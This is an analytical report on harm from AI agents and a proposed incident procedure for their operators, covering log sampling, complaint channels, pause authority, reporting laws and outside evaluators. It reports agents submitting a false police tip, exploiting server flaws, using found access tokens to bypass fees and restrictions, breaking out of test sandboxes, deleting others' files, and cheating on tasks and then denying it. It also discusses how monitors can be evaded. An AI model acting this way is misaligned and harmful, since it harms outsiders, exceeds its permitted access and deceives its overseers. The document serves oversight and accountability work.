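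The repair was also harder. OpenAI could replace HH with a recent predecessor that most users were happy with, but it had no earlier version that was both as capable as GG and safe for someone in a crisis. Training a better model takes months, so it would be unfair to expect one in a weekend. But a break reminder doesn't require a new model, so technical difficulty can't explain that delay.

After August, the delay was due more to OpenAI's decisions. The company had a safer model and knew that some users liked it less. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". People do return to useful products, but they also returned more often to HH, so OpenAI can't tell from the return rate alone whether its engagement is healthy.

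In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis that same month, but gave no target or deadline for reducing the number of people harmed.

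## What is different when the system is an AI agent

ChatGPT can mislead the person typing to it. An AI agent can also send messages, spend money and change files in systems that belong to other people, so it can harm people who have never used it.

Consumer agents with these powers are spreading quickly. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. But some of the best-documented harm to outsiders comes from AI companies' own tests, in which agents reached real websites.

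### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects information about unsolved killings for the Philadelphia police. The model was running an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and invited the police to get in touch.

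Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description of a suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms, so the model arguably followed its instructions. Facebook's written rules had a similar gap, since most of the problems its users reported before 2015 did not violate them.

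The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator saw it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The police say Anthropic alerted them on 7 October. Anthropic says it did so on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete.

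According to the police's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to report it. Most of the delay came at the first step, measurement. Anthropic had a record of the tip but had not looked for it.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, because Anthropic didn't need a finished technical review to tell the police to ignore the tip, and a detective who had believed it could have spent those days looking for a witness who did not exist. The police were also lucky that the tip went to spam. They did not explain why it did, and one with a plausible name and phone number might have got through.

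### What else Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the company's findings into four categories. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool.

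In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any requested file, and used it to get the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly.

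Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that description, because Claude faced no obstacle. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, but the police would have had to investigate the tip either way.

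Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. Anthropic began the review in July in response to a breach at Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to PBS. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and into the platform's systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic first looked for serious break-ins, starting with cybersecurity tests, and only later for milder incidents. That order was sensible, but it meant Anthropic would look for politely worded lies late in the review.

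Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed for this report or the share of runs affected. Outsiders can't tell whether the four categories hold a handful of cases or thousands. The cases all come from tests and internal use, so they also can't show how often customers' agents do the same things.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That judgment favours the company, and outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request. The police account supports it in the case of the false tip, since police found no breach of their systems. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic's report mentions it only as having been briefed.

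Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built software that blocked every case in the report when tested, although Anthropic already knew about those cases before the test.

Anthropic announced the suspension eleven days after it found the tip. Meta usually took far longer to act on a finding, but Anthropic had less to lose because its internal test had no subscribers and earned no revenue. Anthropic's speed is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an operator would restrict a popular consumer agent.

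### Satisfied users and harmed outsiders

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security startup Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. In real life, the person who set the task would have seen the free space and been pleased.

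Similarly, during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee. The project got its data at the agency's expense.

Few Instagram users reported their bad experiences, but Instagram could survey them. The operator of an agent can't survey the outsiders its agent affects, because it has no list of them. An outsider who wants to complain must first work out that an agent was responsible, and whose agent it was. The operator of da.gd, a URL shortening service that Claude had used, did contact Anthropic, but the Philadelphia police had only an anonymous form to work from.

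This also makes A/B tests misleading. Suppose 10% of users' tasks run into a restriction. A cautious version of an agent stops each time and completes 90% of tasks, while a persistent version bypasses half of the restrictions and completes 95%. Users will probably prefer the persistent version and return to it more often. At 10 million tasks a day, it would also bypass 500,000 restrictions a day, and the people those restrictions protect are in neither test group.

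Operators can't solve this by making agents give up at every obstacle. Some obstacles are broken links or badly designed forms that protect nobody, and users reasonably want agents to get past them. But telling these apart from a fee or a deliberate access restriction requires considering the website owner's interests, and completion rates don't measure whether an agent does that.

### Finding the cause in the logs

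The clearest advantage agents have over feeds is that cause is easier to establish. Researchers needed about 35,000 participants to detect a slight effect of Facebook and Instagram on users' mood. With one transcript, Anthropic could establish that Claude had sent the false tip and that its instructions had not ruled out submitting forms.

Operators can also use logs to run experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. If Claude attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

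To test whether Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that it was not. Anthropic reports that the model still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, at least for that transcript. Researchers can't similarly rerun a teenager's year with a different Instagram feed.

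Logs help only if someone searches them, and Anthropic's first search was incomplete. The company used AI agents to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading 100 a day would need about 400 years of full-time work to review that many, so using a model is hard to avoid, even though it may share the blind spots of the models it is checking. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the false tip.

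An operator can't rely on asking its agents what they did. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Anthropic's four incidents were easier to investigate because Claude had not tried to hide evidence.

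This advantage may not last. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors typically review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. If the reasoning became less informative, a record of actions would still help, but investigators would find it harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate workaround.

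### Four parties and no common boss

At Facebook, the problem of many hands arose inside one company, where Zuckerberg could settle any dispute. The people responsible for an AI agent may work for different companies, with nobody in charge of them all.

A travel agency might build a booking agent on another company's model and connect it to a third company's browser tool. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable room, the agent might get it by falsely telling the hotel that the customer is ill. The model's developer could train the model to lie less. The travel agency could forbid the agent from making claims the customer hasn't made, the tool provider could require approval before the agent submits a form, and the customer could read the message before the agent sends it. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to prevent the lie. The hotel would have no reason to suspect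 that an agent was involved.

Evidence can be split up in the same way. The tool provider may have a record of the form, the travel agency may have a record that the task was completed, and the developer may have some of the model's text. The travel agency would need the other companies' cooperation to reconstruct what happened, and any of them might worry that a full account would make it liable.

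The four break-ins by Claude models are a real example involving just two companies. All four happened in tests built by the same Anthropic partner, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies as Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says neither company knew until additional monitoring revealed the problem. The earliest known break-in was in January and Anthropic disclosed the first three in July, so the faulty setup may have gone unnoticed for about half a year.

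Split responsibility can't explain the delay over the Philadelphia tip, though. Anthropic developed the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test, and still took 72 days to notice. A company that both develops and sells a consumer agent, as OpenAI does with Dots, can also investigate much of what its agent does without anyone else's permission.

### How a low rate becomes a large count

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

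The table combines rates from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. It applies them to 10 million tasks, the number Muse's users would generate in a day if each account gave its agent one task.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cases per 10 million tasks | Cases if the real rate is 100 times lower |
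|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 80,000 | 800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 410,000 | 4,100 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | 5.1 million | 50,900 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6.3 million | 62,800 |

The last column is there because Gray Swan built its scenarios to test for cheating, and most everyday requests, such as finding a restaurant, offer less opportunity to cheat. The factor of 100 is a guess. Nobody can convert the test rates into rates for everyday use without knowing how often users' tasks resemble the scenarios. The rates are also for models rather than finished products, which may have extra safeguards.

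An average over 25 scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in one of them. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would average a 0.8% cheating rate. If that scenario involved shared files, an office that used the agent mainly to manage shared files could encounter cheating much more often than that.

Even so, the best model's count is large enough to matter. Suppose outsiders have to spend five minutes on each of 80,000 cases a day, deleting a false form or restoring a file. Together they would lose about 6,700 hours a day, the working time of more than 800 full-time staff. Hardly any of them would file a formal complaint over five minutes. This is the same kind of diffuse harm as a slightly angrier feed, except that the people who suffer it aren't the operator's users.

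Some researchers worry less about cheating itself than about the trouble it signals where the stakes are higher, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's research from August gives this view some support. According to InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low cheating rate would not rule out incidents like the Philadelphia tip, in which the agent had no restriction to evade or score to falsify.

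### Where the comparison with social media fails

A false police tip or a deleted file is a separate event that an investigator can trace, unlike a teenager's depression. An operator of AI agents will therefore seldom be able to claim for years, as Meta could, that the science is uncertain. It could more plausibly claim that it didn't know about the harm, but that excuse is weaker when the evidence is in its own logs.

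Rolling back an agent also achieves less than rolling back a feed. When Facebook changes its ranking, people start seeing different posts. An operator that switches off an agent stops it from sending more emails, but can't unsend those already sent or recover a payment from a stranger's account. Feeds can have lasting effects too. For example, some X users kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. But an agent can do irreversible damage in a single run, so a delay of days may do more harm than it would with a feed.

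Commercial incentives are better in one respect. An agent that fakes a result cheats the user who paid for the work, so developers have a business reason to reduce that kind of cheating. This may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents to businesses, took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test. Developers have much less reason to prevent an agent from doing what its user wants when that harms someone else.

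## An incident procedure for operators of AI agents

The steps below are in the order an operator would take them, and each addresses a failure in an earlier case.

Suppose a company runs an agent that does 2 million tasks a day, such as booking rooms, chasing refunds and filling in forms. In one task out of 20,000, the agent gets what the customer wants by telling a business something false, for instance that the customer is ill. This harms 100 outsiders a day, and at first nobody at the company knows.

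### List the harms before launch

The OpenAI staff who felt uneasy about ChatGPT's flattering update had no measurement to support their concern. Before launching an agent, its operator should list the ways it could harm people who aren't customers and write a rule for counting each. A reviewer can check the log for "stated a fact about the customer that the customer had not supplied", whereas "lied to a business" is too vague for two reviewers to agree on.

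The operator should count near misses too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's distinction between an incident, which causes harm, and a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The lie about the illness is only a hazard if the hotel ignores it. But the operator often can't tell whether the hotel believed it, and counting near misses provides more cases to learn from.

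A longer list covers more harms but takes reviewers more time. If reviewers keep filing cases under "other", the list is too short.

### Read logs at random

Software that flags suspicious logs finds mainly what somebody built it to find. Reviewers who read a random sample can also come across harms that nobody predicted, though rare harms take a lot of reading. If a harm occurs in a share $p$ of tasks, the chance that $n$ random logs include no case is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that has to fall to 0.05, which gives

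$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 20,000, the operator has to read about 60,000 logs. At 1,000 a day, this takes 60 days. By then the agent has harmed 6,000 outsiders.

| Logs read per day | Time to a 95% chance of seeing a case | Outsiders harmed by then | Staff needed, at 100 logs each per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 days | 6,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6 days | 600 | 100 |
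| 60,000 | 1 day | 100 | 600 |
| 2 million | 43 minutes | 3 | 20,000 |

Software can read the logs first, but people then have to check what it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless logs. If it reads all 2 million logs, it flags 90 lies and about 20,000 harmless logs a day. Checking them would take 200 people, who would find one lie in about every 220 logs and probably start to skim. If it reads only 60,000 logs a day, six people can check the roughly 600 it flags, and the operator still has a 95% chance of finding a lie in a little over a day.

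Operators can find lies with less work by reading a larger share of the riskiest logs. Suppose one task in 50 involves asking a business for a refund, and all the lies occur in those 40,000 daily tasks. The rate among them is 1 in 400, so reading 1,200 of their logs should be enough to find one. Ten people who read only refund requests would probably find a lie on the first or second day.

Targeted reading depends on the operator guessing correctly where the harm is, so the operator should keep part of the sample fully random. If the ten people read 800 refund logs and 200 random ones a day, they need a day and a half to have a 95% chance of finding a lie. They would need 300 days to have the same chance of finding an equally common harm outside the refund logs. If the random logs or outsiders' complaints keep revealing harms that the targeted reading missed, the operator is targeting the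 wrong logs.

### Give outsiders a way to complain

If 1% of the harmed outsiders complain, the operator receives one complaint a day. If the operator instead read 1,000 random logs a day, finding the first case would take 20 days on average.

But 1% is probably too high, because it is Béjar's figure for Instagram users, who had a reporting button and knew whose product they were using, unlike a hotel clerk reading an agent's message. If only one harmed outsider in 10,000 complains, the operator gets a complaint about every 100 days.

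The agent could end each message to a business with the operator's name, an address for complaints and a reference number that staff can use to find the log. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI using conversation IDs in this way when its own customers send feedback. However, some businesses will ignore any message labelled as coming from an agent, even if the message is honest.

Complaints should go directly to the people who investigate incidents. Allan Brooks's reports about ChatGPT stalled with support staff. For security flaws, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. In the example, the agent would harm another 300 outsiders in three days, so the operator needs to read complaints faster than that. The operator can also check how well the channel works by comparing the number of complaints with the harm estimated from the sample. If the sample implies 100 lies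 a day and only one complaint arrives, 99 harmed outsiders haven't complained.

### Set the trigger in advance

Facebook's limit on fixes to its feed depended on the undefined word "material". An operator can avoid this vagueness by writing down, before it sees any results, the rate of harm at which it will act.

Suppose the company in the example will tolerate 10 lies a day but not 100. Its daily sample of 800 refund logs should contain an average of 0.2 lies if there are 10 a day, and 2 if there are 100. The daily count varies by chance, so the company must choose between false alarms and delay.

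| Act when a day's sample contains | False alarms at the tolerable rate | Average time to act at the bad rate | Outsiders harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more cases | One every 57 days | 1.7 days | 170 |
| 3 or more cases | One every 2.4 years | 3.1 days | 310 |

If each false alarm stops refund requests for a day, it delays 40,000 of them. The more sensitive trigger would delay about 240,000 more requests a year. If the real problem happens once a year, the trigger would spare 140 outsiders, with roughly 1,700 requests delayed for each one spared. That seems too many when the harm is a small lie to a hotel, but could easily be worth it if the agent were accusing people of crimes.

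Some warnings can't be expressed as a rate. OpenAI has promised to block launches over qualitative warnings even when the numbers look good, and an operator could apply the same rule to an agent already in use. A numerical trigger also stops working if managers raise the threshold whenever the count gets close to it.

### Name someone who can stop the agent

Facebook's integrity teams needed the consent of several departments to change the product. An operator of agents needs one person on duty at all times who can pause the agent without asking whoever is responsible for the target metric. That person's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the metric.

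OpenAI has given a similar power to a committee of its board. According to OpenAI (2025), the Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. The group adds that the public knows little about when or why the committee requested these delays.

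The testimony is encouraging, but delaying a model that nobody uses yet is easier than interrupting a product that customers have paid for. A board committee also can't be on call overnight.

The main drawback of letting one person pause the agent is that the pause will sometimes be unnecessary. The operator could limit the damage by requiring executives to review each pause within two days and give written reasons for ending it. If they do nothing, the pause should continue. An operator should worry if the person has never used this power, even in a drill, or always phones the head of product before using it.

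### Pause, limit or roll back

The person on duty can stop the agent entirely, stop it from doing one kind of task, or restore an earlier version. In the example, stopping the agent only from handling refund requests would affect 2% of tasks.

Blocking any claim about the customer that the customer didn't supply would be better than making customers approve each message before the agent sends it. Approval would protect customers from the agent, but it would do less for the hotel, because a customer who wants the refund may approve the lie.

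Rolling back works only if the earlier version was better. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, the version it restored was also sycophantic. Before relying on the old version, an operator can test it on tasks from saved logs.

A serious objection to pauses is that they hurt people who depend on the agent. Someone who can't use a keyboard may rely on it to order medicine. An abrupt stop can also leave tasks half finished, such as when the agent has cancelled an insurance policy but hasn't yet bought the new one. The operator should therefore let the agent complete safe tasks already under way, give customers a list of the rest, and keep human staff available for urgent ones. These measures make a pause more expensive, but the person on duty will be less reluctant to order one.

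A pause can't undo what the agent has already done. *AIR* (2026) describes software that detects an incident, contains it, repairs the damage where possible and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Its developers tested it on three kinds of agent and marked some incidents as impossible to remedy because the action was irreversible. An operator has to intervene before such actions take effect, perhaps by holding outgoing messages for a few minutes.

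If reviewers find the same lies in tasks that the agent is still allowed to do, the limit was too narrow.

### Keep the records

The operator should stop deleting logs as soon as the trigger is reached, before engineers change anything. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's instructions, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions, along with the exact version of the system and a log of recent changes. They also recommend recording details of the tools it used, such as what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent acted.

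Investigators need this much because the same lie can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three groups, which could all apply to the hotel message:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. Its training may have rewarded completed refunds, however it got them.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings. The hotel's form may have required a reason for cancelling when the customer hadn't given one.
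- Cognitive errors are mistakes in handling information, a label that doesn't assume a human-like mind. The agent may have read "illness" as an example on the hotel's page and treated it as a fact about the customer.

Better training would address the first cause, while the second might need only a rule that the agent must ask the customer when it lacks information a form requires. Without the hotel's page, investigators couldn't tell which repair to make.

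Many operators delete logs too soon to be able to tell everyone affected. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. With 30-day retention, a company that found its first lie on day 60 would have lost the logs of about 3,000 of the 6,000 cases and might be unable to tell those businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements with some approved customers under which the two companies normally store nothing.

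Storing logs for longer puts customers' privacy at risk, since the logs may include private email. As a compromise, an operator could keep a brief record of each message to an outsider for a year and delete the rest sooner. If investigators often ask for logs that have already been deleted, the retention period is too short.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that keeping records doesn't prevent anything by itself, and distinguishes reconstructing a single incident from looking for patterns across many. Looking for patterns matters more for diffuse harm, because one false excuse to one hotel looks too trivial to investigate.

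### Tell the people affected

An operator should warn harmed outsiders as soon as it knows what the agent told them. It shouldn't wait for a full technical review, as Anthropic did before telling the Philadelphia police. In the example, the company would tell each hotel that the message was false and offer to repay the refund. The operator should also alert the developer of the agent's underlying model and any company that supplied its tools, because their other customers' agents may be doing the same thing.

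Notices invite claims for compensation, and sending thousands of notices about trivial events would annoy the recipients. The operator could instead send each business one notice covering all its cases. The operator has waited too long if outsiders first hear about the harm from a journalist.

### What the law requires

Some AI developers must also report certain incidents to a government.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Start |
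|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
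| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's definition after amendments | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets fixed deadlines in place of "undue delay". Signatories have 2 days to make a first report on disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other cases.

The lies to hotels would almost certainly fall below these thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If each lie costs a hotel $200, the agent does $7.3 million of damage a year, spread across many incidents. A $200 loss would hardly count as serious harm to property under the EU's definition.

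The EU's fundamental rights category might cover some slight harms, because its wording does not require a serious breach. It could apply if an agent leaked people's health details or wrote less politely to people with foreign names. Regulators may read the category more narrowly.

Serious harm to scattered individuals is more likely to count. The EU's definition includes a death that a model "directly or indirectly" led to, so one suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify if the company accepted or suspected the link. It probably wouldn't qualify under California's law, which mainly covers stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes.

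These laws have two other gaps. They apply to developers of very large models, so a travel agency that builds an agent on somebody else's model may not have to report incidents. The fixed deadlines also generally start when the developer learns of an incident, which gives developers one more reason not to check their logs for harm.

Companies can report more than they have to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one filing that the AI Act may not have required. In September 2026, OpenAI also published a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, with six reports from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Voluntary reports can cover harms that the laws leave out, but the company decides what to disclose.

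### Measure again

After the fix, the operator should repeat the measurement with the same definition of a case. One day without lies is weak evidence that the fix worked, because even at the old rate, a daily sample of 800 refund logs would contain no lies on about one day in seven by chance.

The earlier formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of lies. If reviewers find none in $N$ random logs, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/N$. To show that the agent tells fewer than 10 lies in 40,000 refund requests, reviewers need to read 12,000 random logs without finding a lie, which takes 15 days.

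Engineers should not simply train the agent until the monitoring software stops flagging it. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. A second group of reviewers, using its own definition of a lie, could catch lies the software no longer flags. If the measured rate of lying falls but complaints don't, the agent has probably found a way around the measurement.

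The operator also has to keep measuring after later updates, since any of them could bring the problem back. This takes up reviewers' time long after everyone else has stopped working on the incident, so a manager looking for savings is likely to cut this step first.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

An operator that carries out all these steps is still assessing its own work. In the autumn of 2026, two companies began letting outsiders work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

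METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This is an improvement. Anthropic could previously veto a METR review or redact any part of it, though it did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

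Anthropic can still remove confidential information. It first used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones.

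A committee of British MPs then asked for the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Two of the agreements with OpenAI, Apollo Research's and Transluce's, have different limits. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms for reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

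| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | 6 staff for 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
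| Other limits on publication | None announced | Staff conversations, unless OpenAI confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figure for METR's staff comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which adds that METR took no payment from Anthropic. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, and will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. The committee will therefore see a version that OpenAI hasn't edited, whereas the head of Instagram saw slides that Meta's lawyers had already changed.

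Critics say OpenAI promised assessors more access, since Altman had pledged "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Von Arx's complaint is serious for diffuse harm because early warnings often appear in staff conversations, as the warning about sycophancy did at OpenAI.

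Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a harm that outsiders could guard against if they knew about it, such as false messages to hotels.

For the company in the example, the largest gap is in what the assessors examine. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's report on Anthropic was about the pace of research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case for assessing models early, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach at Hugging Face. But an assessor who examines only training won't learn how many hotels an agent misled last week.

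An operator could ask an outside evaluator to draw the random sample of customers' logs, count the cases and publish the rate. The evaluator would see private data, so it would have to follow the same confidentiality rules as the operator's own reviewers. The rate of harm would reveal little that a competitor could use, so the operator would find it hard to justify redacting it.

### Gaming the threshold

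Critics of fixed thresholds object that companies will find ways to stay just below them. A dispute about Anthropic's research shows how easily this can happen without dishonesty. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company expressed less certainty in the private version of the report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

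An operator of agents could do something similar by deciding that an exaggeration is not a lie, or by splitting one harm into three categories that each stay under the limit. An outside evaluator who controls the definitions would make this harder.

The operator could also commit to showing each month, with 95% confidence, that the agent tells fewer than 10 lies a day, and to limiting the agent if it can't. If reviewers read 800 refund logs a day for 30 days and find no lies, they can show that the agent tells fewer than 5 a day. If they read only 20 logs a day and find none, they can show only that it tells fewer than 200 a day, and the operator would have to limit it. The operator therefore couldn't avoid limiting the agent by reviewing fewer logs.
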